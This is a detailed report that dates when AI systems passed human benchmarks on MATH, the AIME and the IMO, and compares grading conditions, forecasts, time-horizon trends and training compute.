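| Top 1% of AIME entrants (13 of 15, from 2023) | Best of 1,000, chosen by a scoring function, 2024 exam | o1 | September 2024 | 93% |
| Top 1% of entrants, AIME 2025 (84.4%) | Single attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | By July 2025 | 88.0% |
| Average contestant, AIME I 2026 (about 42%) | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 93.3% |

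## Dating the IMO medal crossings

AI systems reached the IMO's silver cutoff in July 2024, its gold cutoff in July 2025 and a perfect score in July 2026. The reliability of each date depends on conditions that matter less for the AIME, such as who marked the proofs and whether people rewrote the problems for the system first.

### Silver in 2024, with formal proofs

Two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together achieved the first medal-level score. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

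Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose that year's problems, marked the solutions under the IMO's points rules. They gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28, one point short of gold. That score also clears the bronze cutoff, so the bronze and silver crossings have the same date. One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest on the paper, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved.

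AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, modelled it on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof searches possible proof steps with a language model until it finds a proof that Lean accepts. For training, the developers used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the developers trained it further on each proof it found, which prepared it for harder problems.

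A proof that Lean accepts has no logical gaps, but AlphaProof worked under conditions that no contestant gets. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but the other solutions took up to three days, while contestants have 4.5 hours for three problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variations of a problem and learning from its proofs of them until it could solve the original.

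Google DeepMind confirmed a time within the contest limit only for the geometry problem. That solution alone is worth 7 points, nine below the year's bronze cutoff. The 2024 date therefore shows when an AI system could first produce proofs worth a silver medal, but not when one could do so under contest rules. The company also tried a natural-language system on the same problems and called the results promising, but published no score.

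### Gold in 2025, in ordinary language

Shortly before the contest of 15 and 16 July 2025, Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Within a week of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced a gold-medal score. Both systems scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff, with full marks on the five easier problems and no marks on the sixth.

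Google DeepMind's result is better verified. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO confirmed that the five solutions were complete and correct. The IMO did not check the model or how the company had run it.

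The company disclosed several kinds of help. The model explored many possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. The developers had trained it further on theorem-proving data, put general tips about IMO problems in its instructions, and given it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Students also study old solutions and learn tips from coaches, but they can't bring notes into the contest. Luong and Lockhart don't make clear whether the model could consult the collection during the contest.

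OpenAI's experimental model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours without internet access or other tools, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI said in its announcement that they had marked each proof independently and then all agreed on the score. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI did not enter the IMO's own programme for AI companies, so the IMO can't verify the result. OpenAI announced its score over the weekend, although the IMO had asked companies to wait until Monday so that attention would stay on the students.

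OpenAI's score was exactly at the cutoff, so a stricter grader could have lowered its medal. But OpenAI posted its proofs online, where anyone can check them, and Epoch AI found no logical gaps in either company's five solutions. Choosing one company's result over the other's also barely changes the date, because they were announced within two days of each other.

The proofs earned the same marks as good human solutions but did not always resemble them. Problem 1 asks how many of *n* lines covering a triangle of grid points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A person can notice that when *n* is at least 4, one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the case of three lines needs solving, and there the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3. Epoch AI observes that both models needed paragraphs of algebra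 for a step that Evan Chen's solution covers in a sentence, and attributes this to poor spatial intuition.

Systems that write formal proofs also did well in 2025. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of the same five problems, and ByteDance's system solved four, enough for silver. As in 2024, these systems needed the problems translated into formal language and took days to compute their proofs.

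### What released models could do that July

Neither gold-medal model was available to the public when the companies announced their scores. On 7 August, Epoch AI pointed out that the version of Deep Think then available was not the one that had won gold. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that the methods behind its result were not in GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest.

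Balunovic and colleagues tested released models on the same problems. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Two human judges, who didn't know which model had written the proof, marked it with a scheme designed to resemble the IMO's. As in the researchers' AIME tests, the scores are averages over four runs.

| Model | Average score out of 42 |
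|---|---|
| GPT-5 (released after the contest) | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 |
| o3 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 |

All six models missed the bronze cutoff of 19. They would have done worse without the tournament that selected their proofs. One judge who looked at some of the proofs from before the selection estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about 4 points. The best result on a single hard problem was Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 5 points out of 7 on problem 3. Epoch AI counts that problem as solved in at least one of the four runs.

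By this test, the companies' internal models were at gold while the models they sold were below bronze.

### How a pipeline brought released models to gold

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much more out of released models without training them further. Their pipeline is a sequence of prompts that makes one model both write proofs and criticise them:

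1. The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour ahead of finding the final answer, and asks for provable partial results if the model can't find a full solution.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Models can do only a limited amount of reasoning per query, which is too little for a typical IMO problem, so this step gives them room to continue.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as an IMO grader, checks every step and lists the faults without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't fully support it.
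4. The model can go through the list and delete complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the proof using the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one if serious faults keep turning up.

The researchers repeat the whole sequence as often as needed to get an accepted proof.

Requiring five passes makes the check much stricter. Suppose the checker overlooks an error one time in five. If the checks are independent, a proof with that error will pass all five only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵). But the same model does every check, so repeating it won't help if the model never recognises a certain kind of error. The rule also rejects some correct proofs. If the checker wrongly objects to a correct proof 10% of the time, the proof will pass all five checks only 59% of the time. Huang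 and Yang did not measure the real error rates, but in their experience the checker seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would accept.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved the same five problems as the internal models, which would be worth 35 points. It failed on problem 6 with all three. With Gemini, it answered 4,048 tiles, the number in the obvious arrangement, and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The proof relied on each tile lying entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that covers several rows can be left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another.

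The evidence for this gold is weaker than for the two in July. Huang and Yang published every proof in full, but IMO coordinators did not mark them, and Epoch AI noted in August that nobody had independently verified the result. The first versions also included hints to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Without those two problems the score would have been 21, a bronze. Huang and Yang later removed the hints and changed nothing else, and the pipeline still solved both problems, but with more computation.

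MathArena, the project run by Balunovic and colleagues, independently tested the method on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was released. It ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd among the 434 contestants. With the pipeline, it scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third.

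The pipeline makes it harder to say when a released model reached gold. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest, and Huang and Yang conclude that strong models already had the mathematical ability but needed a better procedure to turn it into rigorous proofs. On that view, a released model was capable of gold by the time the internal models achieved it. But researchers can find better ways to use a model long after its release, so dating crossings by the model's release would mean having to keep revising the dates.

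Treating the model and its pipeline as one system is more consistent, since the GPT-4-based system that scored 78.2% on MATH was treated that way. The published results then date the crossing to no later than 7 August 2025 if hints are allowed, or 1 October 2025 if they aren't. Released models therefore trailed internal ones by less than three months.

### The first open-weight gold

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appears to be the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to reach gold level. DeepSeek published the paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in November of that year. Garre and colleagues credit the model with gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Chinese olympiad, and with 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

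The problems from all three contests were online before DeepSeek published these results, so the model may have been trained on some of them. The four-month delay after the first golds is therefore less certain than the delay for released models in general.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores within days of the 2026 IMO, which ended in Shanghai on 20 July. They were Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, and Huawei, whose system is called Celia. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was still in beta and was the lightest of three related models. The company promised to make the model open source but gave no date.

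According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The article doesn't give the time limit, which may have been longer than the contestants' 4.5 hours per session.

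The same article reports an unofficial test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. It is unclear who marked their proofs.

In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Khan describes another unofficial test, run by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Khan reports scores of 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two AI models marked the anonymized proofs, and a third settled disagreements. Losing two points in the marking would have dropped DeepSeek to silver. The leading models were at least 12 points above the cutoff, so they would still have won gold even with fairly large marking errors.

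### Whether the medal comparison is fair

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argues that comparing the 2025 scores with students' scores isn't entirely fair. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she points out that AI models often generate many solutions and submit only the one rated best. This is like several students working on a problem separately and handing in the best of their solutions. If each of four students has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if their attempts are independent. The group gets the full benefit only if it can recognise the correct solution.

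Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a student, made a broader version of this argument on Mastodon. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days to work, rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, lets the students work together and offers hints. The leader submits only the best solution, or quietly withdraws the team if no solution is good enough. Students who would miss bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way.

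Several of these changes match what the AI developers did. AlphaProof was given translated problems and days to solve them, Gemini Deep Think explored solutions in parallel and was given general tips, and Huang and Yang's first version used hints for particular problems. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate how much computation the 2025 systems used, whether people had been involved or if the results could be reproduced. This applies even to the result that IMO coordinators marked.

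Epoch AI replied to part of the objection in its account of the 2025 results. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and its solutions to the five problems it solved had no logical gaps. No automatic checker can confirm a proof in ordinary language, so a model that writes many drafts must also be able to tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Students need the same skill to decide when to abandon an approach or hand in a proof.

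This is a good answer to the complaint about self-selection, but it doesn't make the resources equal, because a 4.5-hour limit doesn't restrict how much computation a company uses in that time. The 2025 scores show that an AI system could produce gold-medal work in the time students get, but not that a single line of reasoning by a model was as good as a gold medallist's.

If several companies tried in 2025 and only the successful ones announced results, the announcements exaggerate how reliably AI systems could win gold. This selective reporting is less of a problem for dating a crossing, which requires only that one system reached the cutoff.

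How many of the crossings count depends on which conditions a reader insists on:

- **Contest time:** Both July 2025 golds qualify, on the companies' word. The 2024 silver does not, and the 2026 perfect scores might not.
- **Official marking:** Gold dates from Google DeepMind's result in July 2025, and a perfect score from July 2026. The 2024 silver had distinguished graders but was not part of an official grading programme, so silver also moves to July 2025.
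- **Problems in their original wording:** The 2024 silver drops out, which moves bronze and silver to July 2025 as well. All three medal levels then have the same date.
- **One attempt, with no parallel work or self-selection:** None of the 2025 golds clearly qualifies. Google DeepMind's model worked in parallel, and Huang and Yang ran their pipeline repeatedly. OpenAI's team told Scientific American that they had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, but did not say whether it made several attempts at once.

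The table gives the date each result was announced or published. "By" means the same here as in the table for MATH and the AIME.

| Medal level | System | Date | Conditions met | Conditions missed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and silver (28) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | Expert graders using IMO rules | Up to three days per problem; people translated the problems |
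| Gold (35) | OpenAI's experimental model | July 2025 | Contest time; original wording; no tools | No IMO marking; unreleased; number of attempts unclear |
| Gold (35) | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | July 2025 | IMO marking; contest time; original wording | Parallel attempts; general tips; unreleased |
| Gold (five problems) | Harmonic's formal system | By August 2025 | Proofs checkable by computer | Days of computation; translated problems |
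| Gold (five problems) | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the pipeline | By August 2025 with hints, by October 2025 without | Released model; original wording; no tools | No IMO marking; repeated attempts; time unclear |
| Gold | DeepSeekMath-V2 | By November 2025 | Open weights | No IMO marking; problems already online |
| Perfect score (42) | dots-note-3.0 and Celia | July 2026 | IMO marking; no human intervention | Length of time limit and number of attempts unclear |

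## Measuring the gap in calendar time

The interval between two markers is the time between the dates when models passed them. The dates below are announcement dates, or publication dates where no announcement came first.

| From | To | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on MATH, majority vote | 90% on MATH, single attempt | 30 June 2022 to 12 September 2024 | 26 months |
| 40% on MATH, single attempt | 90% on MATH, single attempt | March 2023 to September 2024 | 18 months |
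| Average AIME contestant | Top 10% of AIME entrants | Both September 2024 | 0 months |
| IMO silver | IMO gold | July 2024 to July 2025 | 12 months |
| IMO gold | Perfect IMO score | July 2025 to July 2026 | 12 months |
| 90% on MATH | IMO gold | September 2024 to July 2025 | 10 months |
| 40% on MATH, majority vote | Perfect IMO score | June 2022 to July 2026 | 49 months |

### From 40% to 90% on MATH

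The Minerva result came out on 30 June 2022, and OpenAI announced o1 about 26 and a half months later, on 12 September 2024. Subtracting the months alone gives 27. When only the months are known, an interval can be off by almost a month in either direction.

The 26-month figure mixes two scoring rules, since Minerva passed 40% by majority vote and o1 passed 90% on single attempts. Voting normally raises a score, so o1 would presumably have passed 90% under either rule. But another model may have reached 90% by majority vote before September 2024, so 26 months is an upper limit on the gap when both scores use voting. When both scores use single attempts, the gap is 18 months.

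The human scores add more uncertainty than the choice of rule. The student who scored 40% had a plausible range of 19% to 64%. If the student's true score was 64%, which the best majority-vote score passed in May 2023, the gap to 90% shrinks to 16 months. If the student's true score was 40% and the medallist's was 68%, the bottom of the medallist's range, the gap is 11 months.

### One contest a year

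The IMO takes place once a year, so the time between AI systems first reaching silver and first reaching gold in live contests is always zero or close to a whole number of years. The observed gap was 12 months, but a system could have become good enough for silver at any time in the year before July 2024, and good enough for gold at any time in the following year. The real gap could therefore have been anything from a few days to nearly 24 months.

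The 12-month gap also depends on counting the 2024 silver, which took longer than the contest allows. If only results achieved within contest time count, silver and gold both date to July 2025, and the gap is zero.

On 22 July 2026, a year after the gold-medal result, Richard Chen reported Xiaohongshu's perfect score of 42 points. The best scores from 2024 to 2026 were 28, 35 and 42, an increase of one problem each year. These equal increases don't establish that progress was steady, because the problems changed each year and a solver that gets either full marks or nothing on each problem can only improve in steps of seven points.

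Language models took four years and three weeks to go from 40% on MATH to a perfect IMO score. Measured from GPT-4's single-attempt score in March 2023, the time was three years and four months. Both figures leave out any part of the human range below 40% on MATH.

### Two AIME markers in one announcement

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored far below that year's average AIME contestant. In September, o1 passed both the average and the top-10% mark with a single attempt at each problem.

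The measured gap between the two crossings is zero, but OpenAI probably had partly trained versions of o1 that scored between average and excellent, and it published no dates for them. The actual gap could have been as long as the four months between the two models' announcements, so an interval of zero to four months is more accurate than zero.

Counting only released models gives a different answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, passed the average contestant but not the top 10%. The full o1 came out about three months later, in December.

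The time between passing the top 10% mark and the top 1% mark depends on the scoring rule. o1 passed the top 10% mark in September 2024, and it also passed the top 1% mark that month when a scoring function chose among 1,000 samples. On single attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the first model with a dated result above the top 1% mark, by July 2025, so the gap is at most ten months.

### The same medallist on two tests

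The three-time IMO gold medallist who took the MATH test scored 90%. Models reached that score in September 2024 and the IMO gold cutoff ten months later, in July 2025. MATH therefore did not measure everything that sets a gold medallist apart.

The ten-month delay is unsurprising for a test with a low ceiling. The medallist lost marks only through slips, so the score didn't measure how hard a problem the medallist could solve. A model could match that score without being able to solve anything harder than the hardest problems in MATH.

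Results from early 2025 support this explanation. Epoch AI noted before the 2025 IMO that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on that year's USAMO. Models had passed 90% on MATH months earlier. The USAMO was harder for them partly because it requires proofs, which MATH never tests. It isn't clear from the ten months how much of the delay came from proof writing and how much from harder mathematics.

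The delay was also long partly because the IMO is held only once a year. OpenAI announced o1 two months after the 2024 IMO, so the next live contest was ten months away and the gap could not have been shorter. The USAMO results suggest, however, that general-purpose models wouldn't have won gold much earlier even if there had been a contest every month.

The ten-month gap depends on the medallist's true score on MATH under the same time limit, which is uncertain. If that score was 68%, the bottom of the plausible range, models passed it by majority vote in May 2023, and the gap is 26 months. If it was 97%, even o1's 94.8% was too low, and the gap is shorter than ten months. AI systems also passed the markers in a different order than their difficulty suggests. Google's specialised systems reached IMO silver two months before a language model reached 90% on MATH.

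### Forecasts for MATH

In August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score over the next four years through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions.

| As of 30 June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

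Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected so much progress. Alexander Wei, then his PhD student, thought everyone else was too optimistic and predicted 30% by July 2025. That month, Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal score at the IMO.

A straight line between the forecasters' figures of 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025 reaches 40% in about December 2024. Models actually passed 40% two and a half years earlier. Steinhardt thought that 80% by about 2028 would fit the predicted trend, so the climb from 40% to 80% would have taken at least three years. Models did it in 26 months at most. The forecasters were further off about when the climb would start than about how long it would take.

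The 2022 error was large because the Minerva result happened to come out on the day the forecasts were due to be checked. Steinhardt says in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that it raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If the forecasts had been checked a day earlier, they would have looked slightly too optimistic.

But the forecasters had also given very low odds to a score as high as 50%, and a day's difference can't explain that. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, so some forecasts looked more confident than the forecasters were. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without that restriction. They gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

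Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a prediction of the MATH score for June 2023. The actual score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was also well calibrated.

Checking such a forecast requires a scoring rule, as does dating when a model passed a human baseline. Lightman and colleagues obtained the score of 69.6% by taking a majority vote over GPT-4-based solutions. Steinhardt explains that their 78.2% did not count because they had trained the system on data that the forecasting question did not allow. Counting it would have raised the result by 8.6 points.

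### Forecasts for the IMO

A larger group made predictions about both tests in 2022. The tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

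| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict Minerva and perhaps ran out of time to take it into account. The experts' median was 80%, close to his own 80.7%.

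The same participants overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity and on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, so the superforecasters' weaker results on AI were not typical of their forecasting.

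A single unlikely event is weak evidence against a forecast. When well-calibrated forecasts give many independent events an 8.6% chance each, about one in twelve of those events should happen. The MATH and IMO results both depend on the same improvements in language models, so counting them as two independent failures overstates the evidence.

### The bet on a gold medal

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the IMO. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their final probabilities. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Both used the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test with time limits. However, Yudkowsky dropped its requirement that developers release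 the AI's code before the contest, and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

Yudkowsky won. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes in 2025, and Christiano agreed with the decision. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, and they had agreed in advance that a yes would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Neither man expected gold, so the result shows that Yudkowsky was less wrong but gives little support to any specific timetable.

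The prediction was only about gold. Christiano said bronze or silver would not surprise him and put their chance at perhaps 20%, so the 2024 silver did not count against him. He also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem on a paper, and that prediction held up better. Under his rule, the hardest problem was normally problem 6, which neither July 2025 system solved. In 2024 it was problem 3, because that problem was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

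One reply to the post, by a former IMO silver medallist, came close to describing the 2025 result. He argued that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because a paper can have five problems that suit a machine. He said a specialised AI might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, both gold-medal systems scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was also combinatorics.

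Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

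### What forecasters got right

A later forecast for harder mathematics was almost exact. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes 421 people's predictions of the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected rapid progress in AI. Their median prediction was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

The best score was 2% when the survey began, but many respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised it to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before o3 gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher figures. The same thing had happened with MATH, where forecasters failed to expect Minerva's jump and then predicted the following year well.

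These cases suggest that forecasters are worst at predicting when models will start to improve on a test they almost completely fail. Once scores are rising, people can extrapolate. The errors therefore don't show that forecasters always overestimate how long models take to get from a weak human score to a strong one, and nobody in these examples was asked that question directly.

Knowing the trend doesn't prevent every error. In mid-January 2026, a Planned Obsolescence writer predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Within months the writer decided the prediction had failed, but then found on closer inspection that the case was less clear.

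### How fast the length of solvable problems grows

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do without human help, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that horizons for contest mathematics and similar intellectual tasks were doubling every two to six months. On Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style practice papers, they doubled about every three months.

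The method resembles the formula that Ding and colleagues use for the chance that a student solves a problem, with time in place of ability and difficulty. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *c* is the chance of guessing correctly (one in 1,000 on the AIME) and *β* sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. METR found an average *β* of about 0.6 on its software tasks. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon solves 77% of 15-minute problems, 50% of one-hour problems and 23% of four-hour problems.

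METR then finds the *h* that best fits each model's published results and draws the trend through only the models that set a new record.

The human time is the least certain input. METR estimated it for Mock AIME without timing anyone. A staff member who had taken the real AIME four times divided the exam's 180 minutes among the 15 problems, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. That gives about 5 minutes for the first problem and 24 for the last. METR then adjusted for failure by assuming that a contestant who would score about 10 solves the first problem 98% of the time and the last only 10%. If ten such contestants each spend 24 minutes on the last problem and one succeeds, they have spent about 240 minutes in total for one success, and METR uses roughly that figure.

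This adjustment shortens the doubling time considerably. It makes the last problem nearly 50 times as long as the first instead of five times, a difference of 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. If models take the same number of months to get from the first problem to the last, a doubling time of three months under METR's method would be about seven months without the adjustment. METR warns that the trend is fairly sensitive to the estimated task lengths.

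The human times for MATH come from one person, the same staff member, who timed himself solving problems without a calculator. He got 24 out of 28 (86%) right.

The crossing dates give a rough check on METR's doubling times. On Wei's scale, the time a top human needs rises tenfold from MATH to the AIME and tenfold again to the IMO, and each tenfold step is 3.3 doublings. GPT-4 solved 42% of MATH in March 2023, and o1 solved 74% of the AIME 18 months later, or about five and a half months per doubling. The IMO gold came ten months later, or three months per doubling. Both figures are within METR's range, but the models' success rates rose from step to step, and the end of the last interval was set by the date of the IMO.

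*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a forum comment, argued afterwards that METR's trend on software tasks could have predicted the 2025 gold. A reply objected that software times can't simply be carried over to IMO problems, and that mathematics results pointed to a later date. Google's unreleased Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May 2025. To raise the success rate to about 80% on problems of the same length, the horizon has to grow fourfold, which takes six months if it doubles every three months, and the IMO was only two months away.

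Newer estimates cover other kinds of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes METR's 2026 update for software, which found that time horizons were doubling faster than the earlier estimate of every seven months. The tenfold yearly growth in the title equals a doubling about every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* tested models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt asked the same model to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem, rather than timing people, and says that real human times would be better.

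A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, for models answering without written reasoning. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. They also compared their overall trend with METR's original trend for software tasks, where models could reason in writing. They put METR's doubling time at 182 days, which is about half Redwood's and slightly shorter than the seven months METR reported. Redwood says the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from models writing out their reasoning before they answer.

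## Measuring the gap in training compute

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a language model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH. Sixteen months later, Minerva passed 40% by majority vote with 540 billion parameters, roughly 2 × 10²³ times fewer. The calculation went wrong because a model's score depends on how its developers train it, as well as on its size and training compute. The same problem affects every attempt to use training compute to measure the gap between two markers.

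### The extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. They don't say which models they fitted, but two of their results reproduce their estimate of the parameters needed for 40% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of 1.5 points over 1.18 orders of magnitude, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33.1 points would take 26 more orders of magnitude, from 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters to about 10³⁵.

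A trend measured over 1.5 percentage points can't support an extrapolation over 33. The same calculation with GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, gives an estimate a million times smaller. With only a few worked examples to learn from, GPT-3 scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion, and a line through those two scores reaches 40% at about 10²⁹ parameters.

For ordinary language models, though, the original line was fairly accurate. It predicts a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM, the general-purpose Google model of that size from which Minerva was made, scored 8.8%.

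Most of the jump came from different training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained PaLM on another 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 95% of them from mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and took care to keep the formulas intact. PaLM had already trained on 780 billion tokens, so the extra training added only 3% to the compute. This training raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%, and majority voting accounted for the rest of the jump.

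Minerva also wrote out its working before giving an answer. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that doing this lowered their models' scores, and they concluded that models couldn't yet make use of their own reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues called a model with 10³⁵ parameters impractical and used the number to argue that progress would need better algorithms. Their experiments also suggested that training data could matter a lot. After training on a large collection of exercises with worked solutions, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one 130 times larger that had not been trained on them.

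### Comparing the models that passed each marker

The most direct way to measure the gap is to find the training compute of the first model to pass each marker and divide one figure by the other. For a language model with published details, the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of 6. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

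Minerva has 5.40 × 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on 780 + 26 = 806 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 5.40 × 10¹¹ × 8.06 × 10¹¹, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with the 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists for PaLM alone.

OpenAI has not published the same details for GPT-4, the first model to pass 40% on single attempts. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. GPT-4 therefore used about eight times as much compute as Minerva to pass 40%, though it did so under the stricter single-attempt rule.

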